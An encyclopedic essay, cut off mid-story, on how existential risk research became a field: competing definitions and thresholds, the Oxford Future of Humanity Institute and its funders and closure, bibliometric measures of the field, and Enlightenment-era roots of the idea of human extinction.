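# Existential risk research: how it became an organised field and which earlier projects it continues

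## What an existential risk is, and why the field's origins are disputed

Existential risk research, which some of its members call Existential Risk Studies, is the academic field that studies events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Researchers focus on climate change, engineered organisms and advanced artificial intelligence, but also study nuclear war, asteroid impacts and large volcanic eruptions. Scientists and writers had worried about several of these dangers for decades before anyone studied them as a single class. The field took shape after 2002 and now has its own institutes, funders and methods.

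The field's origins are disputed. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an existential risk, because any definition broader than human extinction requires some idea of what humanity would lose.

### Two definitions of existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. A stolen car is a personal and endurable risk, while a fatal crash is personal and "terminal". A recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom used the term "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal, which, if they came about, would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

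An outcome can be terminal in Bostrom's sense without causing death. He counts a life sentence in prison as terminal for an individual because it irreversibly takes away the chance to live the sort of life that person hopes for. Humanity could suffer something similar and survive, for example if civilisation collapsed and never regained its technology, or if a world government became too stable for anyone to overthrow. Extinction fills only one of his four categories of existential risk. Bostrom writes that a Nazi-style Reich that fell after ten years would be horrible, as would a world war with conventional weapons, but he classes both as endurable rather than terminal because humanity could eventually recover.

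Bostrom also means "risk" relative to what people know. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, but he still calls the test the first man-made existential risk, because there was room for doubt at the time.

The shorter definition, now at least as common, comes from another Oxford philosopher, Toby Ord, who writes in *The Precipice* (2020) of "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord distinguishes three ways of losing that potential: a world without humans, a world without civilisation and with no way to restore it, and a world whose civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form. He expressly excludes new dark ages from which civilisation recovers. He also extends "humanity" beyond our biological species to any new kinds of moral agents that humans might give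 rise to, in a passage that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* reprints.

The two wordings differ slightly. If humanity permanently lost half of what it could have achieved, that would surely be a drastic curtailment of its potential, but less clearly the destruction of it.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives several reasons not to adopt the simpler definition of existential catastrophe as human extinction. Humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition would at least have to specify premature extinction. *Homo sapiens* could also go extinct by slowly evolving into another species with the same capacities, which need not be a catastrophe. And analysts of these risks worry just as much about some outcomes that leave survivors.

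Including those outcomes creates a problem, because nobody can observe at the time that they are permanent. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and has technology that makes it impossible to remove, though only its inner core knows this. The population keeps hoping for a liberation that will never come, and that hope is rational given the evidence it has.

The remedy she leans towards uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's or event's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred lives has an expected value of ten lives. An existential catastrophe is then roughly an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Immediate and painless extinction would remove all of it. Suppose a new global tyranny has a 90% chance of lasting for ever, which would leave the future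 worth 5% of its former expected value, and a 10% chance of falling with no lasting harm. The future is now worth 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%, or 14.5%, of its former expected value, a loss of 85.5%. Greaves thinks one could reasonably set "a large fraction" at 50% or at 90%. This tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe at 50% but not at 90%.

### Global catastrophic risk and its thresholds

Global catastrophic risk is a looser term for a risk of serious harm on a global scale, from which recovery may be possible. Researchers disagree about how much harm is enough. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review written for the United Nations' disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, lists the proposed thresholds. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković proposed ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of economic loss. In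 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation set the threshold at the death of 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today, and many researchers have adopted that figure as shorthand. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed 25%, or about two billion people, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply.

Sundaram and Mani estimate that Covid-19 killed between seven million and twenty million people, so by deaths alone it may or may not have been a global catastrophe under the loosest threshold. It fell far short of the 10% threshold, as did the 1918 influenza, which killed 5.4% of the people then living even by the highest estimate of a hundred million deaths.

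The Black Death of the fourteenth century did pass 10%. Kemp and colleagues chose 25% to separate unprecedented catastrophes from those humanity has already been through, such as the Black Death. Sundaram and Mani, however, also report estimates that the plague killed more than half the world's population. If those estimates were right, 25% would have a precedent, and the reason for choosing it would no longer hold.

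Sundaram and Mani call both the ten-million and the 10% figures arbitrary. In 2014, Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh tried to avoid numbers by defining a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system. Their definition is more meaningful but much harder to apply to a given case.

### Four events, sorted

The disagreements are easier to see with examples. Imagine four events:

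- A pandemic kills 15% of the world's people, about 1.2 billion, and the rest recover.
- Civilisation collapses and half of humanity dies, but within three centuries the survivors' descendants have regained everything.
- A world government takes power with little bloodshed and keeps almost everyone in misery for ever.
- Every human being dies, and no successor of any kind remains.

The table sorts them under five definitions. The "broad" column covers Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, which give the same answers here. The "narrow" column uses the working definition from Sundaram and Mani's review, which is extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. The last three columns use different death tolls as the threshold for a global catastrophe.

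| Event | Existential (broad) | Existential (narrow) | 10 million deaths | 10% of people | 25% of people, with systems disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic killing 15% | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Collapse, then recovery | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent global tyranny | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only those who use the number of deaths as their criterion disagree about whether the pandemic qualifies. None of these definitions of existential risk would include the worst natural disaster in recorded history if the survivors recovered.

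Different meanings of "collapse" have caused confusion between two well-known estimates. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that civilisation had about an even chance of surviving the century. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. In Oxford Alumni's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Ord said that Rees meant any collapse, including one from which civilisation might recover, whereas his own estimate covers only a collapse without recovery. So the two figures do not contradict each other.

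Under Greaves's approach, the collapse could count as an existential catastrophe even though humanity later recovered fully. If the survivors had only a one-in-four chance of recovering, and a future without recovery would be worth almost nothing, the collapse removed about three quarters of the future's expected value when it happened. That is enough to count if the threshold is a loss of 50%.

Only the broad wording covers the tyranny, since civilisation has not collapsed under it and hardly anyone need have died. Sundaram and Mani take the common view that existential risks are a subset of global catastrophic risks, at the extreme end of the same scale, but this is true only if "catastrophic" means serious damage to human well-being. If researchers measure catastrophe by the number of dead, a bloodless and permanent tyranny is an existential risk but not a global catastrophic one.

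Even extinction, which all sides agree on, is a less clear case if something survives. In one of Bostrom's extinction scenarios, a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than people, annihilates humankind in pursuit of a mistaken goal. But the machine would also be intelligent life that originated on Earth. On a literal reading, the scenario would therefore not meet the first half of his definition and would have to count under the second half, as a loss of potential.

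### Five accounts of where the field came from

The word "potential" links the definitions to the field's history. In 2002 Bostrom explained it partly through "posthumanity", a future condition in which people have used technology to pass far beyond present human limits. His list of existential risks includes a peaceful world that never reaches this condition because the technology proves too difficult. He also considered whether a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years away would count as an existential risk, since almost everyone then alive would be dead before it happened. He wrote that it would if a desirable future were defined by reference to the people alive at the time of writing, but he did not settle whether it should be defined that way. Cremer and Kemp (2024) conclude in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach has ethical assumptions built into its central term.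 Others reply, in effect, that the term no longer carries those assumptions, and the narrow definition in the table mentions neither posthumanity nor potential.

The dispute is about which earlier project, if any, existential risk research continues. It matters in practice if the answer affects whether anyone should believe the field's claims.

One account traces the field to the Enlightenment, the eighteenth-century European movement which held that people should use their own reason to decide what to believe and how to act. On this account, the field extends that idea from individuals to humanity as a whole, which has come to see its survival as its own responsibility.

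A second account starts with the scientists who warned the public, especially after 1945, about the dangers of nuclear weapons and other products of research. On this account, the field continues their warnings under a new name.

A much less flattering account traces the field to transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and through it to eugenics, the movement to alter human populations by controlling who has children. On this account, the field's real concern is a particular kind of improved humanity, and extinction matters because it would prevent that humanity from coming about.

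In the account from moral philosophy, the field is much younger and grew out of a recent argument that the worst thing about extinction is the loss of everyone who might have lived afterwards. That argument leads to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then. Longtermism spread through effective altruism, a movement Ord helped to start, which uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources.

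The last account places the field, or at least its more recent work, within disaster science. Disaster researchers explain a disaster by the hazard, the weaknesses that let it do harm, and the people and systems exposed to it.

These accounts may be compatible. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, fit four of them into a single history, in which concerned scientists came before the field proper and three "waves" followed, shaped in turn by transhumanism, longtermism and disaster studies. They add that later waves did not replace earlier ones, and that many researchers moved between waves without noticing any great change in their views. If so, the accounts disagree mainly about which of these influences still provides the field's rationale.

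### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show whether it is true. Beard and Torres report that early reading of science fiction influenced many scholars in the field. A novel may well have led someone to study asteroid impacts, but it has no bearing on whether such impacts cause mass extinctions. The discovery of a huge crater in Mexico was important evidence on that question. Philosophers call rejecting a claim simply because of its source the genetic fallacy. It is also a mistake to accept a claim for that reason, so descent from the Enlightenment would not make any estimate of extinction risk more accurate.

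Origins matter more when evidence is scarce. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and he described this as his subjective opinion. Readers cannot check such a figure against a record of past human extinctions, so they have to decide how far to trust his judgement, and it helps to know what shaped it. If the same influences would have led him to this figure whether or not it was right, the figure deserves less weight, but that isn't evidence that the probability is lower.

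Bostrom reasons this way himself. He suspects that some futures feel plausible only because they make good stories in films and novels, and he advises readers to discount their intuitions accordingly. Critics can fairly apply the same test to the field if they show that the suspected influence affected the judgement in question.

No experiment can settle questions of value, such as whether a world that never becomes posthuman has lost something. Cremer and Kemp trace the dominant definition to transhumanism, longtermism and utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being). Someone who rejects all three has good reason to reject that definition, but no reason to change their mind about whether an engineered virus could kill everyone, which is a question for biologists. The broad concept also keeps some use for people who doubt that extinction would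 be so terrible. As Greaves points out, many of them would still want a word for a permanent tyranny.

Cremer and Kemp also object that most people do not share the values in the definition, and that it is undemocratic for a small group to speak for humanity based on those values. Their objection is about who has the right to choose, so it would apply even if the values were correct.

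## How the field was organised after 2002

When Bostrom published *Existential Risks* in 2002, the subject had no institute, conference or budget of its own. The philosopher John Leslie had already written a book about the end of the world, and Rees was about to publish his. Beard and Torres nevertheless date the field from Bostrom's paper because it treated the dangers as a single class, while earlier writers had mostly discussed them one at a time. The paper drew heavily on transhumanism.

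Existential risk research needed money and jobs to grow from a paper into a field. Any account of which earlier projects it continues has to fit the record of who funded and employed the researchers and what they then worked on.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom was working at Oxford when he learned that James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur turned philanthropist, planned to fund research there on the future. In 2005 Martin gave the university over £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a small part of the gift funded the institute for an initial three years, with Bostrom as director.

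The institute's share came to £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, according to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg, one of the institute's first researchers, warns that his history is not unbiased. He finds it surprising that the institute ever started, because academic funders like research that has prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home, and the institute's work had none of these.

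Human extinction was a secondary topic for the institute at first. Its first major project was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. The Oxford team worked on cognitive enhancement, meaning ways of improving memory or thinking. Besides Bostrom, the institute had only three salaried researchers in these years. They produced 40 journal papers and five books between November 2005 and July 2007, but Sandberg concedes that they may have done a fair amount of this work to meet grant requirements.

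The team's start in human enhancement is evidence for tracing the field to transhumanism, though somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because Sandberg says the team used the European project partly as cover for questions it cared about more. Still, the team chose to apply for that grant, and Sandberg lists enhancement among the institute's three main interests at the time.

Catastrophe was another of the three. In 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risk, and Bostrom and Ćirković published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the essay collection that brought the term into general use. AI was one of several topics at the conference. Sandberg regards the event as a milestone because it brought together people who had been working on separate dangers.

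The turn to AI came soon afterwards and was partly unplanned. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. The enhancement work wound down from about 2010. The institute held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012.

Given these dates, Open Philanthropy's money came too late to cause the turn to AI, though people often credit (or blame) effective altruism for the field's interest in it. The foundation, which is close to that movement and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, made its first major grant to the institute only in 2017. In Sandberg's breakdown of income from 2005 to 2016, 60% came from Martin's school at Oxford, 20% from private donors, and 20% from Amlin, a reinsurance company that wanted to know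 whether insurers were creating a new danger by all relying on the same catastrophe models.

Open Philanthropy's grants to the Future of Humanity Institute, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, explain how large it became. The second grant was about three times what the Martin school, Amlin and private donors had together given up to 2016. Just before the Covid-19 pandemic the institute had around 40 staff. Its largest team eventually worked on the governance of AI, and in 2021 that team left Oxford and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

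### Why Oxford closed it

From 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, stopped it from hiring and raising funds. Much of the £13.3 million stayed unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg's explanation is "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The institute's staff wanted to move quickly, but the faculty had rigid rules and slow procedures. An administrator once counted 308 emails to get a small grant paid into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Staff jokingly made that amount of work a unit of administrative effort, called "the Oxford".

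Oxford has said very little about the closure. In a statement to Ough, the university wrote that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It acknowledged the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" but gave no reason. Bostrom told Ough that the university had told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

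Some former staff partly blamed the institute itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once its administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Ough also points out that the Global Priorities Institute, another young institute in the same faculty, outlasted it, so the faculty's rules did not force every unusual institute to close. However, Bostrom's institute had grown larger than the faculty and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers.

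In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 came to light, and Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere. Bostrom says it also told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The email cannot explain the freeze, which had begun more than two years before it came to light, but the scandal probably made it harder for staff to find the institute a new home.

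None of these explanations depends on whether the research was good, though an academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it".

### The other institutes and their donors

By the time Oxford closed its institute, the field no longer depended on it. Seth Baum had founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge followed in 2012 (Sundaram and Mani, who work there, give 2011), with Ó hÉigeartaigh as its first executive director. The Future of Life Institute dates from 2014. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, helped found both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute.

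Tallinn has remained one of the main donors. Elon Musk, another early donor, praised *Superintelligence* in public and gave Bostrom's institute what Ough calls the first major funding for work on AI safety. Some institutes also fund one another. In 2015 researchers at the Oxford institute received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* records that a later grant of $1 million to the Cambridge centre paid for a five-year director's post from July 2023.

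Beard and Torres think money and people may have been effective altruism's most significant contribution to the field. Writing about the period up to 2020, they judged that a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority", were effective altruists with longtermist convictions. This was the impression of two people who knew the field well, not a survey result. Critics object to the influence that so few donors can have on what researchers study.

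Events in 2022 showed how exposed the field was to the fortunes of its patrons. Sam Bankman-Fried, a young billionaire who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was planning to give large sums to longtermist causes. Ough writes that every other person in the Oxford institute's building seemed to be travelling to and from the Bahamas that summer, where Bankman-Fried was based. FTX collapsed that autumn, and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had swindled millions of people. The institute lost a prospective rescuer, and the fraud damaged the reputation of effective altruism and everyone associated with it.

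The field still has plenty of money in late 2026. Tallinn gives much of his through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports many kinds of organisation besides research institutes. The fund expected to distribute $34.92 million of his money in its 2025 round (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). For 2026 it estimated $10 million to $20 million for its general track alone (*SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*). The charity Founders Pledge lists an October 2026 grant for talks on the nuclear risks of AI.

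The Cambridge centre is also active. The University of Cambridge introduced S.M. Amadae as the centre's new director in May 2026, and Bobokova's *CSER Opportunity* advertises a research post there funded until July 2029. The Future of Life Institute works on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, and published a new edition of its AI Safety Index in summer 2026.

New people are still joining the field, some from far outside the original circle. In September 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, announced a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers, another Fields medallist, joined its advisory panel and explained why in a blog post, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He writes that he is no expert and doesn't know how worried to be, but that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number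 of lives saved would be over eight million. Longtermists use the same kind of expected-value argument, but his counts only people who are alive now.

### How large is the field?

The most thorough attempt to measure the field is *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025). In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and found 3,437 documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk".

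They then grouped the documents by shared references, assuming that papers which cite the same works are probably about similar things. A shared reference counts for less if many documents cite it. A work cited by only two documents adds 1/2 to the strength of the link between them, while a work cited by 200 adds 1/200 to the link between any two of them. This keeps a widely cited paper from making all the documents look alike.

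The team dropped documents with hardly any links to the rest. Its members also read through the groups and removed any that most of them thought irrelevant, such as papers that use "existential risk" in connection with a patient's illness. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters: foundations, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnologies.

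The field's output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Some of these mention the field's terms only in passing, but a separate bibliography that researchers checked by hand shows the same trend. Around a quarter of each year's documents are about AI and slightly fewer are about climate change, but there is no cluster on nuclear war.

Authors in the United States and Britain account for about 60% of the publications. About three quarters of the authors are men, according to software that guesses gender from first names, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. Baum and David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, have published the most. A small group wrote most of the documents in two of the clusters, foundations and food security, but not in the others.

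Sundaram and Mani found a similar geographical pattern in the Scopus database, where only 1.1% of the publications came from Africa. They also write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, but their appendix lists a graduate school in Kyoto and a centre in Beijing among the institutes mainly dedicated to studying them.

The field's apparent size depends heavily on the method used to measure it. Sundaram and Mani's searches of Scopus found only 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk". The OpenAlex search also covered the full text of documents where it was available, so it picked up many that mention a term once. Most of the people who then decided which documents were relevant worked in the field, several of them at the Cambridge centre or the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, two of the institutions that publish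 most. They were probably the best people to judge, but they were also deciding what counted as part of their own subject.

Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that any search for these two terms will miss research on the same dangers under other names. Scientists have simulated the climate and the food supply after a nuclear war for decades, most of them without using the word "existential". Much of the work on ecosystem collapse and extreme climate change is missing for the same reason. The count even excludes a paper that members of the team wrote about growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, because it uses neither term.

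The review also misses much of the technical work on AI, because researchers publish it on online forums that scholarly catalogues do not cover. AI may therefore be an even larger part of the field than the review suggests. The absence of a cluster on nuclear war shows only that nuclear researchers already had a field of their own, not that existential risk researchers owe nothing to them.

### Three waves

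Beard and Torres offer the best-known history of the field's ideas. They divide the field into "waves" according to how researchers define the key terms, what they value, how they classify risks and what methods they use. The table gives the main differences.

| Wave | What researchers want | How they sort risks | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from 2002 | A future that fulfils humanity's potential, in transhumanist and utilitarian terms | By cause, such as an asteroid or a virus, and by how humanity loses its potential | Tracing one chain of causes; reasoning from humanity's own place in time |
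| Second, after 2009 | The most good possible, counting people in the far future | By how important, neglected and solvable each problem is | Expected value, subjective probabilities, surveys of experts |
| Third, in recent years | Safety from present dangers, with no single ethical theory | By hazard, vulnerability and exposure | Study of whole systems, disaster research, policy analysis |

Beard and Torres say that the waves are not cohesive social groups or schools of thought, and their own examples show how much the waves overlap. They treat a 2014 paper by Baum and Handoh as an early sign of the third wave, but *Superintelligence* appeared the same year. They also cite work by Sandberg and Cotton-Barratt, both at the Oxford institute, when discussing the third wave.

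Researchers also number the waves differently. Beard and Torres put Bostrom's work in the first wave, but Sundaram and Mani, in their summary of the scheme for the United Nations, put it in the second. If two researchers at the Cambridge centre can count the waves differently, the boundaries are probably too imprecise to support much argument.

The bibliometric review shows the field spreading from general and philosophical work to particular problems, with a cluster on food security appearing from 2015. This fits the story of a third wave, but it does not settle whether the waves are real. The clusters are groups of documents with similar references, and people with quite different values may cite the same texts. For example, there is no longtermist cluster, and papers about future generations are in the foundations cluster with papers on definitions and methods.

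Beard and Torres work in the field they are classifying. They place some of Torres's research in the third wave, and they write noticeably more favourably about that wave than about the first. Their scheme is useful as a list of what changed, but it is weak evidence that the field has abandoned its earlier commitments.

### Governments and the United Nations

In 2022 the United States passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires officials to assess such risks and account for them in national disaster planning. The Act sets no minimum death toll. According to Sundaram and Mani, it covers risks severe enough to cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" or significant harm to human civilisation. That could include events that kill far fewer than 10% of the world's population, the threshold many researchers use.

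The Act's examples are nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, supervolcanic eruptions, collisions with asteroids or comets, and the accidental or deliberate misuse of new technologies. This list is close to the field's own, though Sundaram and Mani say it is unclear how the drafters chose the examples. In 2024 a homeland-security research centre run by the think tank RAND published an assessment of these risks over the next thirty years.

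The United Nations has taken up the subject mainly through its disaster-risk office. In 2023 that office and the International Science Council worked with the Cambridge centre and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance to publish a briefing note on hazards that could escalate into global or existential catastrophes. They commissioned Sundaram and Mani's review to inform the note. Sundaram and Mani also helped write the note, so it shows that officials were willing to listen to the field, but not that they reached the same conclusions independently.

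Older concerns still dominate elsewhere in the UN. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson searched the UN's digital library and found that 69% of mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war, as cited by Jehn and colleagues. Jehn and colleagues also write that many countries do not yet use existential risk research in their national risk assessments, partly because other problems seem more pressing.

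### Is it a discipline?

Disciplines usually have their own journals, degrees and methods. Existential risk research has no journal of its own. *Futures* comes closest, but in the bibliometric review it is a common outlet only for the foundations cluster. Researchers who study AI or reasoning about risk tend to publish in *AI & Society* instead. The field has regular conferences at Stanford and Cambridge, but almost none outside the United States and Britain.

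Degrees in the field are recent. The Oxford institute gave scholarships to doctoral students whose work fitted its interests, but they took their degrees in law, engineering, zoology and other established subjects. Cambridge now has a master's degree in Global Risk and Resilience. One of its purposes is to "credential new cohorts of researchers and practitioners", according to *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, the university's advertisement for a lecturer to start by September 2026. In it, the university calls the field "emerging" and offers funding for the post for an initial three years.

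It also indicates the methods the centre wants: risk assessment, modelling of complex systems, scenario exercises, horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of new problems) and policy work. All of these are used in other fields, such as engineering, insurance and military planning. Existential risk research has done more to bring such methods together than to invent its own.

Researchers in the field do share a question and a few texts. Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 collection and Ord's *The Precipice* are the most prominent works in the review, and researchers in most clusters cite foundational works, probably for their definitions. Outside the clusters on foundations and food security, though, many authors discuss existential risk without making it their main subject. It is fair to call this a research field, and Jehn and colleagues call it a firmly established one, but "discipline"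 would be too strong. They recommend more conferences and perhaps a dedicated journal, but say the field may be too small for a journal and might make more connections by publishing in those of other fields.

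## The account from the Enlightenment: humanity made responsible for itself

Existential risk research has been an organised field for little more than two decades, but the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan traces it back to the Enlightenment. He argues that people in that period stopped assuming that God or nature would look after humanity's survival and began to see it as their own responsibility. The abstract of his *X-risk* (2020) describes present efforts to measure and reduce the danger as "the continuation of a project initiated over two centuries ago".

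Moynihan claims that hardly anyone could take permanent human extinction seriously before the eighteenth century, and that anyone who lives by reason ought to want to prevent it. He thinks the first claim, which is historical, supports the second, which is philosophical. In *The end of the world*, published in The Conversation, he writes that recalling how people first came to care about the future helps to show why they should still care. But either claim could be true without the other, so they need separate tests.

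He is not a neutral observer, because he worked with Bostrom's institute at Oxford and has been a visiting fellow at the Cambridge centre. The critic Tyler Austin Harper, who accuses him of leaving out eugenics, calls him the Oxford institute's "informal in-house historian" in *Elites Against Extinction*, published in the Los Angeles Review of Books.

### Apocalypse, extinction and the principle of plenitude

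Moynihan argues that extinction is a modern idea, even though people have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, because religious prophecies describe something quite different. In the Christian version, God ends history to judge it, the dead live on elsewhere, and the ending completes the moral order. If humans simply go extinct, nobody passes judgement, no better world follows, and the physical universe carries on with no one in it to care.

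Unbelief alone did not produce this picture. In Wiblin's interview *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, Moynihan says that ancient materialists did not arrive at the modern idea either. He thinks the main obstacle was the old doctrine that everything possible exists at some time, which the historian Arthur Lovejoy named the principle of plenitude in 1936.

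Moynihan distinguishes three versions of the principle. In the basic version, whatever can happen will happen. In a stronger one, it will happen again and again. In the strongest, everything possible is happening now and always will be.

The basic form allows for permanent extinction. Humanity has already existed once, which satisfies it, and if permanent extinction is possible, that too must happen some day. The conclusion that humanity would return also requires recurrence and an older idea of possibility, in which the possible is whatever happens at some time or other. Philosophers now usually call something possible if it involves no contradiction, whether or not it ever happens. Aristotle combined the older idea with a past that had no beginning. He reasoned that if a species could vanish for ever, then in infinite time it would have vanished already. Since the species are still here,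 he concluded that they cannot perish.

The Roman poet Lucretius is harder to classify. He wrote that the world was ageing and would one day fall apart, and some modern readers have considered him an early believer in extinction. But he also wrote that nature replaces whatever is lost and that other worlds have their own peoples.

Many Christian thinkers had a moral reason for the same confidence. They believed the universe contains as much good as it can, so an empty world would be a waste that God would not allow. Galileo thought an uninhabited world was impossible because nothing could morally justify it. Leibniz denied that anything in the universe was "fallow, sterile, or dead". When Copernicus's followers showed that the Earth was one planet among several, many educated people assumed the others had inhabitants too. A British astronomer wrote in 1750 that the destruction of the Earth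 would matter as little in the universe as a birthday or a death does here.

The early science of the Earth followed the same pattern. In an essay for the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, Moynihan describes how Robert Hooke proposed in the late seventeenth century that earthquakes had wiped out whole species, and how Edmond Halley suggested that the shock of a comet could destroy every living thing. Both men imagined disasters large enough to end humanity, yet assumed that people would reappear and fill the Earth again. Halley thought this had already happened several times.

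Doubts appeared around the middle of the eighteenth century. In 1750 the French surgeon Claude-Nicolas Le Cat published a theory of the Earth in which destruction and renewal alternate, but did not make clear whether humans would return. When a shocked reviewer demanded to know, Le Cat answered that there were enough dead people and animals in the ground to interest the inhabitants of the next world, "if there be any". In the 1770s Baron d'Holbach, a French materialist, made fun of the belief that other planets have inhabitants like us. He wrote that if the Earth were destroyed, our species would disappear with it.

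Moynihan overstates the case when he says, as he often does, that permanent extinction was unthinkable before this period. Le Cat's reviewer must have understood the possibility to be shocked that Le Cat had left it open. It is safer to say that almost nobody whose writings survive took it seriously. Moynihan accepts that the record is incomplete, and compares himself to a palaeontologist, who should never assume that the oldest known fossil of a species was the first of its kind. But he tells Wiblin's listeners that refuting him would take a writer of 300 BC with as much insight into humanity's future as Toby Ord. A single ancient author who clearly expected humans to die out and never return would be enough to show that the idea was thinkable.

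### Fossils, populations and probabilities

Moynihan credits three new sciences with weakening the old confidence: the study of the Earth, the study of populations, and the mathematics of probability.

Medieval scholars often explained fossils as jokes of nature, stones that happened to look like animals. Later naturalists accepted that fossils were the remains of creatures, but some matched no known living species. According to Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, the English naturalist John Ray supposed that the missing species still lived in unexplored regions. That became harder to believe in the 1740s, when reports of enormous bones arrived from Siberia and America.

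Moynihan's timeline *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020) records the next steps. By 1755 the French naturalist Georges Buffon accepted that species had died out in the distant past and wondered which animals would inherit the Earth after humans. In 1778 he tried to calculate how long the planet would remain habitable by taking the cooling times he had measured for heated metal balls and scaling them up to the size of the Earth. His figures were badly wrong, but he concluded that the Earth would one day become permanently uninhabitable. Georges Cuvier, who compared the anatomy of living and fossil animals, argued in the 1790s that repeated catastrophes had destroyed much of life. By 1800 he had identified 23 extinct species.

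The discovery of the Earth's long history also removed a premise of Aristotle's argument, which depended on an infinite past in which everything possible had already had time to happen. Once geologists had evidence of a time before life on Earth, humanity's survival so far no longer showed that it would last.

The study of populations also mattered, because people who think of humanity as one population with a total can imagine that total falling to zero. In Montesquieu's novel *Persian Letters* (1721), one of the letter-writers believes that the world has been losing people since antiquity and warns that it could become a desert. The world's population was in fact growing, but he was reasoning about the whole species from a supposed trend, without reference to divine judgement. In 1758 the Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus added the genus *Homo* to his classification of living things, which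 put humans on the same list as the other animals.

Reasoning about human extinction required probability because no one had ever seen it happen. Gerolamo Cardano had worked out the odds of dice games in the sixteenth century, but those games can be repeated, unlike extinction. Thomas Bayes's essay, published posthumously in 1763, gave a rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, and later researchers used it to reason about events without precedent. Whether such probabilities deserve trust is still disputed.

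### Lalande's comet

In 1773 the French astronomer Jérôme Lalande published a study of whether a comet could hit the Earth. Halley had correctly predicted that a comet would return in 1758, so astronomers knew that comets obey the same laws as planets. Lalande recognised that the planets' gravity might shift the path of a comet that now passes well clear of the Earth's orbit until the two paths cross. Even then, the comet and the Earth would collide only if they reached the crossing point at the same time, which Lalande knew was extremely unlikely.

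He was due to present his paper to the Academy of Sciences in Paris on 21 April. A rumour soon spread through the city, and then through France, that he had predicted the end of the world for 20 or 21 May, though the paper contained no such prediction.

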